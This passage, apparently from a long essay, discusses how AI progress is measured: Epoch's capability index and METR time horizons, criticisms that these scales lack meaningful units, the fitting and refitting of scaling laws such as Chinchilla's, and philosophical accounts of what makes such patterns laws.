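Capability explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Errors for single models can still be large. For example, the formula's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is less than half the measured horizon. Capability still explains more of the variance than most single benchmarks do. The median was 62% among the 18 benchmarks with enough data for the comparison.

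Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40, so the horizon doubles every 0.19 units. Epoch AI estimates that a doubling took about five points on the public index when the index launched. If that rate still held, GPT-6 Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would equal 3.4 doublings, for a horizon of about 38 hours. METR could not have checked that figure with its 2026 task collection, because 38 hours is more than twice the collection's 16-hour limit.

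The formula also explains why the two graphs of AI progress look different. If capability rises by 0.55 units every year, as Ho and colleagues estimate for the best models, the exponent rises by about 2 every year and the horizon grows by a factor of 7.6. The same progress is a straight line on the index and an exponential curve in minutes. As long as the conversion still works, forecasters who extend either graph will predict the same date for any given horizon and disagree only about whether to call the progress steady or explosive.

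Units can still cause confusion in such a forecast. Ho and colleagues project a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028, which their formula converts to 1,900 hours. That is 48 weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of 168 hours. They report 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 that includes 11 but not 48, so they seem to have counted 168-hour weeks. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, so a reader who also took the 17 weeks as working time would understate the forecast by a factor of about four.

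### The case that there is no good y-axis

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that neither graph shows how fast AI ability is growing. His essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August 2026. He accepts that the scales usually rank models in roughly the right order, but denies that they measure how far apart the models are.

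His argument starts from the difference between what a test measures and what we want to know. Sprint times have a true zero and equal intervals, and running faster helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. If speed and football ability are even loosely related, the faster player is probably better, other things being equal. To infer how much better, we would need a relationship almost as exact as a law of nature.

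Another problem with the index is that its intervals depend on the function chosen to link capability to score. If three successive models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-curve puts them 0, 0.85 and 2.20 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The second improvement is then 1.6 times as large as the first, whereas a straight line makes the two equal. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%. It fitted their data as well as the S-curve did, explaining 86.8% of the variance compared with 86.4%, so the scores could not show which set of intervals was right.

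Lewis thinks this choice makes little difference overall. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a graph of ranks would look much the same. But ranks are a poor measure of ability. If a company released a hundred small updates instead of one large one, the best model's rank would rise by a hundred places instead of one, even though the total progress was the same.

Even a perfectly fitting link function would leave the size of the steps open. If we define S = e^C and T = e^D, the formula for the index becomes

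score = S^α/(S^α + T^α)

Using S instead of C gives the same predicted score for every model on every benchmark, even though S rises exponentially when C rises in a straight line. Benchmark results therefore can't show which is the better measure of ability. The usual reason to prefer C is that every benchmark then has the same S-shaped curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts that real benchmarks are so uniform. A statistical method called Mokken scaling doesn't need this assumption, but it recovers only the order of the models.

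The choice of benchmarks may also distort the scale. Test-makers design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, and since 2024 many new ones have tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Lewis found that the slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. He suspects that the index has tilted towards what newer models do best, which could explain some of its faster rise since 2024. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the same slopes would appear if benchmarks had become better at separating models and the index had correctly allowed for this.

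To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues dropped some at random in each of 100 trials. In 95% of the trials, the estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. They also found capabilities only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report than on those they don't, a difference that chance could explain. The trend apparently doesn't depend on a few benchmarks or on companies gaming the ones they report. But neither test answers Lewis's objection, because dropping benchmarks at random doesn't remove a bias they share, and a benchmark can favour reasoning models whether or not companies report it.

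Lewis has a simpler objection to measuring ability in minutes. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the curve is exponential because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student may answer an exam question thousands of times faster than someone who has to learn the subject first, but few people would call the student thousands of times more able. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself.

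He also describes an odd result in METR's calculation. If we change the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter. The short failures had made the fitted curve slope gently. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rises, as expected of a more reliable model.

Nobody disputes that each generation from GPT-3 to GPT-5 improved on the last, but the relative size of the two jumps depends on the choice of scale. Ho and colleagues score the three models at 1.01, 1.62 and 2.61, which makes the second jump 1.6 times as large as the first. Lewis calculates that, measured in minutes, it was about 30 times as large. Yet Ho and colleagues note that many people found the second jump less impressive. They suggest that smaller releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made GPT-5 less surprising, and that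 scores for early models are too sparse to trust. Both explanations are reasonable, but we would need a separate measure of ability to check them.

### Thermometers, chess ratings and money

Epoch AI claims that its index does more than rank models. Its guide calls the scale linear and says that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. That caveat is sensible, but it leaves impressiveness as the only thing the points are supposed to measure, and the reactions to GPT-5 are some evidence that they don't measure it.

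Lewis accepts that people can judge some distances. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, without being able to say how many times closer. Similar judgements might support a claim that GPT-5 improved on GPT-3 by more than Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5, but they would not support a claim that progress has become 1.9 times as fast.

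A reader of Lewis's essay replied that even temperature is less straightforward than he implies. Thermometers that rely on different physical effects agree at the points where we calibrate them, such as freezing and boiling, but can disagree in between. Cooling something by one degree is also far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, so equal degrees are not equal in every respect. The reader argued that scientists use a scale because it helps them predict things, and that they keep checking where it fails.

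Lewis also makes a comparison with thermometers. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly, and physicists settled on a scale by improving their theories and instruments together. He thinks AI measurement might develop in the same way, and mentions the regular relationship between loss and training resources as a possible start. But measures of AI disagree much more than those thermometers did, since one rises in a straight line while another rises exponentially. AI researchers also have few fixed points comparable to freezing and boiling for calibrating a scale.

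Another approach is to define the unit by an outcome. Chess players have ratings, called Elo ratings, that predict results:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A and B are the players' ratings, and for games that allow draws the formula gives the expected score, with a draw counting as half. A player with a 100-point lead should score 64%, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. If we define strength as 10^(rating/400), doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. Strength is then a ratio scale, with zero for a player who always loses. Data can also help to choose the link function. Chess organisers switched to the present curve because an earlier one predicted too few upsets. AI benchmark scores close to 0 or 100% are too noisy to settle the choice this way.

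The index would have a similar unit if every benchmark had the same slope, because one more unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on all of them. With unequal slopes, the factor is 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 7.4 on one with a slope of 2. Developers could choose benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, but that would take a lot of work and exclude many useful tests. The unit would still measure only success at answering test questions. That is a smaller problem for chess, because being good at chess is almost the same as winning, though a program that never loses to a person is not infinitely better at chess.

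One advantage of task length is that it is measured in hours of work, which people understand and employers pay for. An exponential rise in hours could be an exponential rise in something useful, even if it is a poor guide to intelligence. So far, usefulness does not seem to track task length closely. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and early 2026, while the results of METR's studies of AI's effect on programmers' speed, as Lewis summarises them, ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats about the gain.

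Lewis thinks money is the least bad unit, because the price people will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them. One reader replied that, on the trend of the time, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years, which suggests that a trend can be unsafe to extend even when its unit is meaningful. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones and comparing samples of different models' work side by side. Jeff Caruso, another reader, is setting up a panel to judge how close AI is to a defined threshold, and will publish the panel's combined probability. Probability has a clear scale, but Caruso admits that the definition of the threshold is open to the same objection.

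Nobody has shown that equal steps on the index or in METR's minutes are equal gains in ability. This matters little for forecasting when a model will pass a particular test, because any scale that predicts the test result will do, but it matters more for claims about how fast models are improving. Smoothly stretching the axis multiplies the slopes just before and just after a sudden break in a trend by the same amount, so their ratio stays the same. But researchers estimate slopes over months or years, and an uneven scale can change the ratio over periods that long. Switching from old benchmarks to new ones can also produce a break in the trend even when there was no break in the models' progress.

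### People and models on one line

The formula for the index implies that a model with a higher capability should score higher on every benchmark. That is a fair approximation for language models, which mostly improve at many things together, but it fails when people are included. Most people get nearly full marks on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and score close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. Whichever group is given the higher capability, the formula wrongly predicts that it will score higher on both benchmarks. A different link function would not help, because the formula gets the order of the scores wrong as well as the distances between them.

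In 2026, a group of researchers rebuilt the index with nine human groups as additional test-takers, ranging from average people to committees of experts. To put everyone on one line, they had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then built a version that keeps those benchmarks and gives each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, and the weighted sum replaces the single capability:

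score = g + (1 − g)·σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the abilities, the a's are the benchmark's weights, d is its difficulty and g is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. In this formula, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

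They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Ability | Typical tests | Best models compared with people, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, simple physics in pictures | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and graduate science questions | Above every human group |
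| Agentic capabilities | Long practical tasks, including programming | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and common sense | Below people, but without recent data |

"Human level" falls at a different point on each of these scales, so it can't be marked at one point on a single line. The four-ability version also predicted held-out scores much better than the single line did. Lewis suggests that one line works within each group but fails between them because human brains resemble one another, and language models do too. He adds that a bat scientist might be astonished by human vision but find our sonar atrocious.

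The models' lead in science comes largely from tests that reward wide recall. On a chemistry benchmark, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But every model since 2023 has scored above the human groups in science, and the early ones were not doing the work of scientists. The human lead in legacy question answering is based on benchmarks that nobody has run on the latest models.

The positions of the human groups are also uncertain. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, and the calculation gave inconsistent answers until they added two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and they made it more likely, though not certain, that a new release improves on the previous one in its family. Even then, only six of ten runs agreed. The other four fitted the scores equally well but placed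 people much lower on agentic capabilities and somewhat higher on fluid intelligence. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person at abstract puzzles and about to pass every human group at long practical tasks. More tests of people would reduce this uncertainty the most, because the human positions on agentic capabilities depend on only a few measurements.

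## How a scaling law is fitted

The definition of loss does not change when new benchmarks come out, and researchers control a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. They can therefore train many small models, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a larger model that would be too expensive to train twice.

### From small runs to a formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at the AI company DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are the pieces of text a model predicts. The researchers recorded each model's final loss and fitted this formula:

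L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants found by fitting.

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. After "the capital of France is", one word is nearly certain, but after "she opened the door and saw", many words are reasonable and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. Researchers can't observe E directly, so they estimate it from how the losses flatten out.

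A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and this loss would remain even with unlimited text. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Adding the two terms assumes that more text reduces loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Hoffmann and colleagues expected exponents of about one half based on theory, but they estimated the actual values from the data.

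A program finds the five constants by adjusting them until the logarithms of the predicted losses are as close as possible to those of the observed losses. It gives large errors less weight than squaring them would, so a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. The program can settle on values that are better than any nearby but not the best overall, so the researchers ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting combinations and kept the best result. They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

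For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these constants give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, they give

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND and the second model needs 100 times as much as the first. The typical probability (geometric mean) given to the correct token rises from 14.4% in the first model to 16.3% in the second, and would be 18.5% if the loss reached its floor.

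Developers can also use the formula to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. Doubling the size of the model means halving the text. For a compute budget C, the loss is lowest when the number of parameters grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is one half, so model size and the amount of text should both grow with the square root of compute, which keeps the number of tokens per parameter constant.

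Most large models of the time were far from that balance. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, of which 0.05 comes from its limited size and 0.25 from its limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on a large set of exam questions. This was good evidence for the advice to use more data, but weaker evidence for the exact constants, because many different constants would have favoured the smaller model.

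### What a refit changed

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in two other ways, and the formula's estimate differed from both. For Gopher's compute budget, the formula gave about 40 billion parameters, while the most direct method gave 67 billion.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a graph in the original paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. Then they fitted the same formula again.

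| Constant | Published in 2022 | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

Part of the difference came from rounding β to 0.28 from 0.2849, the value in the original paper's source file. Because D is so large, this rounding raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The larger problem was that the original fitting program stopped too early. It averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining improvements too small for it to detect. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this.

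The early stop also explained why Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a suspiciously narrow 80% interval for the exponent a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate was 0.51, with an interval about 50 times as wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 points from the published graph by another method and obtained an exponent of about 0.50, with a similarly wide interval.

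The three sets of constants give these losses:

| Parameters and tokens | Published | Unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.89 |

For the small model, which is well inside the range of the experiments, the unrounded constants and the refit agree to two decimal places. The refit has a higher floor and a smaller data term, and at that scale the two differences cancel. At larger scales the data term shrinks, but the difference between the floors remains. The refit's floor of 1.82 is slightly above the loss of 1.81 that the published constants predict for the largest model, so if the refit is right, no amount of compute would lower the loss to 1.81.

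The refit also changed the advice developers would take from the formula. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, and the refit implies about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used. The correction therefore supported their main conclusion but replaced the most quoted formula in their paper.

### A straight line with the wrong slope

An earlier and larger disagreement was over how to divide compute between model size and data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied models at OpenAI with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly with size, data and compute. Their main formulas had no floor, though they noted that the curves must eventually flatten. They concluded that, for compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. With 10,000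 times the compute, this rule would make the model about 830 times larger and use 12 times as much text. Under the 2022 rule, both would grow 100-fold.

Developers followed the earlier rule for about two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules directly with a budget of 10^21 operations. They trained one model with 4.7 billion parameters, close to the size the earlier rule recommended, and another with 2.8 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

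They suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so short runs stopped before the rate had fallen. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by recreating the older set-up and correcting it one step at a time. They measured a, the exponent for model size, after each step:

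| Set-up | Exponent a | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 set-up | 0.84 | 99.9% |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.71 | 99.8% |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 99.3% |
| Learning rate lowered on time | 0.57 | 99.8% |
| Settings tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 99.7% |

The starting value of 0.84 is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and then partly corrected it. Lowering the learning rate on time moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, so the suspected cause made little difference. Some accounts still give a version of the old explanation, such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which gives unfinished training runs as the cause.

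The three corrections that mattered all concern small models. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns a model's internal numbers into probabilities for every token in its vocabulary. This omitted about 10% of the compute for the larger models in the experiment but about 90% for the smallest. Their warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the entire best training run for some small models. They also processed half a million tokens per training step, so small models got only a few hundred steps. These choices distorted the results at the lower end of the graph and changed the slope of the fitted line.

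Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They used the original and refitted versions of the newer formula to simulate 20 models of the sizes in the 2020 study. Then they left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. The simulated data gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, although the exponent in the underlying formula was close to one half. Without those parameters, the true relationship is a curve, but a short stretch of it looks straight.

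R² would have given a forecaster no reason to prefer an exponent of 0.50 to one of 0.84. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, which covered a roughly 2,000-fold range of compute, the most misleading fit had the highest R². R² measures how closely the points follow a line, so it cannot detect an error that shifts them systematically.

The corrected rule applies only to a particular goal and kind of model. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it will be cheaper to run. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to models that generate text by a different process, and found that these models need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the 2022 rule suggests. The constants also depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained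 Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to losses on another collection of web pages and got a floor of 1.87.

### Tests on larger runs

A more demanding check is to fit the formula to small runs only and compare its predictions with larger runs. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) fitted a power law with a floor to an image-recognition model's error rate after training on up to 500 million images. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted almost equally well, because a different floor could compensate for a different exponent. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 best predicted the error rate at one to two billion images.

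They then compared four formulas on about 90 tasks and found that the most flexible one usually predicted best. It allows for a flat stretch at the start, where a model does no better than chance, before the power law begins. For each task they fitted the first half of the curve and predicted the second half, so the predictions reached only twice as far as the data. Planning a model with 100 times the compute requires extrapolating much further.

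*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues on the recovered data from 2022. The formula fit the full set well, but when fitted only to the lower-compute runs, it predicted the higher-compute runs less accurately as the gap in compute widened.

*Skaling* (2026) measured the same problem on a newer collection of runs. The 2022 formula explained 99.5% of the variance, yet its error on runs far outside the fitted range was about three times its error on runs inside it. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid of sizes and data amounts, the error on distant runs grew another fourfold. An alternative formula, in which the effects of size and data depend on each other, cut that error by more than 80%, but with the full grid it was hardly better than the 2022 formula on distant runs. This suggests that the choice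 of formula matters most when the experiments cover few combinations of size and data. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out that fitting L(N, D) requires well-tuned runs across a broad range of combinations, while fitting a curve of loss against compute alone requires only the best run at each compute budget.

Scaling laws fitted to careful experiments can predict loss well at compute budgets moderately larger than those in the fit. Porian and colleagues used their tuned settings to choose the size of a model trained with about three times the largest compute budget in their fit. Its loss, 2.943, was in line with the trend. A power law with a floor extrapolated well for the tuned models but badly for the others, so Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good settings.

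A prediction also needs a margin of error, which most fitted curves lack. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that a flat stretch can mean that a model has almost reached its limit or that it has not yet begun to improve. Formulas that allow for breaks can fit either outcome once it has happened. Error also grows when a formula is applied to an unfamiliar model family. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that formulas fitted to predict task scores from loss were about four times less accurate in this case, even when the researchers supplied the true loss.

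### Reinforcement learning and time to answer

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The usual measure is then the share of tasks solved, which cannot exceed 100%, so researchers use a curve with a ceiling:

S = S₀ + (M − S₀)/(1 + (K/C)^b)

S is the score after using compute C for reinforcement learning, S₀ is the score at the start and M is the ceiling. K is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. This formula is a special case of the flexible one that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed. Well beyond K, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power law, in the same way that the loss approaches its floor.

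Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted such curves in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that some changes to the training method raise the ceiling, while others mainly affect how quickly a model approaches it. They also predicted the later scores of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its earlier ones.

Early results leave the ceiling very uncertain, which was one of METR's reasons for not fitting an S-curve to its time horizons. Suppose b is 1 and a model starts at 20%. After one unit of compute, its score is 23.6% with a ceiling of 60% and K = 10, and 23.8% with a ceiling of 100% and K = 20. Noise would easily hide that difference, but after 100 units the scores are 56% and 87%.

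Developers can also spend more compute when a model answers a question, either by letting it reason for longer or by letting it try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so its total rises more slowly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), described the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts by

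share solved = exp(−a·k^(−b))

Here a and b are new constants, and the share approaches 100% as k grows. On a benchmark of software repairs, one model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. A curve through those two points would reach 70% at 2,500 attempts.

That ceiling of 100% applies only if someone can recognise a correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. Software tests can often do this for a program. Brown and colleagues found that, without such a check, the accuracy of picking the most common answer stopped rising after a few hundred attempts, even though the share of problems with at least one correct answer was still rising.

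## What kind of law a scaling law is

Porian and colleagues' experiments showed that a close fit is not enough to justify expecting these formulas to keep holding, even though calling them laws suggests that they will. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a pattern a law, which differ in how much they help a forecaster predict untried runs.

### Four accounts of a law

David Hume argued that we only observe events of one kind regularly following events of another, and never observe one event forcing another to happen. Views descended from his, which Dewar and Weatherall (2026) describe as probably the leading ones today, hold that laws are just summaries of regularities in nature. A scaling law easily fits this description, since it summarises the losses of hundreds of training runs, but many coincidences fit it too. No sphere of uranium is a mile wide, because that much uranium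 would explode. Presumably no sphere of gold is that wide either, but only because nobody has collected enough gold. Regularity alone does not distinguish these two cases, and a forecaster needs to know which of them a scaling law resembles.

David Lewis tried to separate laws from accidental regularities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* explains that he imagined all the true ways of organising facts into a few axioms and their consequences. A system that lists every fact as an axiom is strong but not simple, while one whose only axiom is 2 + 2 = 4 is simple but contains almost no information. On his account, the laws belong to the system that best balances simplicity and strength. The limit on uranium follows from physics that any good system would include anyway, whereas the limit on gold would need its own axiom.

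Researchers face much the same trade-off when they choose a scaling formula. The five-constant formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is a compromise between listing every run's loss and saying only that larger models do better. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) gives up some simplicity for a formula in which model size, data, training steps and other settings can all vary at once, and reports considerably more accurate extrapolations. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) goes further and replaces the five-constant formula with a small neural network, which predicts losses better but doesn't provide a law that people can read. *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature* (Dorst, 2018) revises Lewis's account to explain why people want laws. If they want them for prediction, scaling formulas do well, because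 developers choose the formula's inputs, such as model size and data, before they train the model.

But Lewis's best system has to cover all the facts, including training runs nobody has done yet. So his account may be right about what a law is without helping anyone tell today whether a particular formula is one.

Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that the textbook equations for heat flow or electric current hold only while one kind of cause is operating. In later work she argued that regular behaviour usually comes from a stable arrangement of parts shielded from interference. A scaling experiment is such an arrangement, with one model design, one collection of text and carefully tuned settings. The scaling law describes what that arrangement does, and there may be no law outside it.

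In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward counts a relation as causal if it still holds when someone deliberately changes one of its variables. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Stretching a spring does increase its pull, in proportion to the stretch as Hooke's law predicts, until the spring deforms permanently. Scaling laws pass this test over the range of the experiments, because researchers set the model size and the amount of data themselves and the loss changes as the formula predicts. Like Hooke's law, they can be causal and useful without holding everywhere. A forecaster can use Woodward's account to check which changes a scaling law has held under.

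### What has to stay the same

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the loss follows a predictable power law "within an architectural family", meaning among models of the same basic design. The data and the training recipe also have to stay the same.

Changing a model's design sometimes barely affects the scaling exponent. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, note that transformers, the design behind current language models, improve with size at about the same rate as LSTMs, an older design. Over a large range of sizes, the losses of the two designs differ by a constant factor. That factor can still matter a lot. With the paper's exponent of 0.076, a model whose design gives a 10% lower loss matches a model of the other design four times its size. Other design changes affect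 the exponent itself. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, found that widening an image classifier raised its exponent for data, up to a critical width.

Bahri and colleagues also changed the data. Adding random noise to a set of small photographs strongly affected the exponent. Merging 100 categories of object into fewer, broader ones changed the classifiers' performance but not the exponent, which suggests the exponent depends more on the images than on the categories used to classify them. Barkeshli and colleagues simplified language in stages, until each word depended only on the one before it. The exponent for model size shifted steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

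Researchers can sometimes turn a background condition like this into a variable. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam and Chen, 2025) adds a term for data quality to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and tests it by corrupting the training data with different amounts of noise. The extended law accounts for changes in quality that would have made the old law's predictions wrong, at least for that kind of corruption.

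Choosing the training examples carefully might even make error fall faster than a power law. With randomly chosen data, cutting an error rate from 3% to 2% may take ten times as many examples, because most new examples repeat what the model already knows. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analysed a very simple network that learns to sort points into two classes. With random examples, its error falls in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of examples. If it trains only on a fixed fraction of a growing pool, such as the hardest tenth, the error at first falls exponentially but then returns to the power law. If the fraction shrinks as the pool grows, the exponential fall continues. Sorscher and colleagues also trained image classifiers on three standard collections and again did better than a power law.

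This is good evidence that the exponent is not a fixed property of learning, but it does not yet show that progress will be easy. The improvement is per example kept, so the pool of raw examples has to grow faster than the training set. Someone also has to rank the examples well, and most of the ten ranking methods that Sorscher and colleagues compared did badly on the largest collection. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less, and beating the power law requires keeping ever smaller fractions.

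The training recipe also matters, as Porian and colleagues showed by correcting the 2020 recipe. Barkeshli and colleagues have preliminary evidence that a different rule for setting learning rates and initial parameters uses parameters more efficiently. If so, the best number of tokens per parameter would change with scale.

AI companies change all three conditions between generations of models. A law fitted to one recipe can help a company choose the size of its next large run with that recipe, but it does not describe the company's successive products.

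### Laws found before their explanations

Simon and colleagues hope that theory will eventually explain scaling laws. They compare them with the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found in measurements and explained later. In 1619, Johannes Kepler published the rule that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Isaac Newton derived it from gravity nearly 70 years later. Robert Boyle found that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Physicists later explained this by molecules hitting the walls of the container.

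The explanations also showed where the laws fail. Kepler's rule is slightly wrong because planets pull on one another, and Boyle's law fails when a gas is so compressed that the size of its molecules matters. Scaling laws have no agreed explanation that would show where they fail. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent, though they think behaviour this regular strongly suggests a simple cause.

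Lists of famous laws leave out formulas that looked equally promising but failed. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode popularised the rule that planets lie at distances of 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ from the Sun, where the Earth's distance is 1. The rule fitted the known planets, with a special exception for Mercury, and then successfully predicted the distances of Uranus and the asteroid Ceres. But it put the next planet, Neptune, at 38.8, when its actual distance is 30.1. Most astronomers now regard the rule as a coincidence.

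Scaling laws have better support than that rule because researchers can test them by training models of any size they can afford, whereas nobody could move a planet to test the rule. But scaling laws are less universal than Kepler's law, whose exponent is the same for every planet. Hooke's law, also on Simon and colleagues' list, seems a closer match. Many springs follow it, but engineers have to measure each spring's stiffness, and the law stops holding when a spring is stretched too far.

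People who think intelligence is many capacities have another objection to comparisons with physics. Oldenburg and colleagues explain that these critics believe the comparison assumes intelligence has universal building blocks, which is the point in dispute. A law about loss can avoid this objection as long as nobody treats loss as a measure of intelligence.

### Exponents from the dimension of the data

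A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but photographs of the same face vary in far fewer ways, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light. The number of independent ways in which data vary is their intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan derive the exponent from it:

1. Suppose a model with N parameters divides the space of possible data into about N small cubes with sides of length s. Filling a d-dimensional space takes s^(−d) cubes, so s = N^(−1/d).
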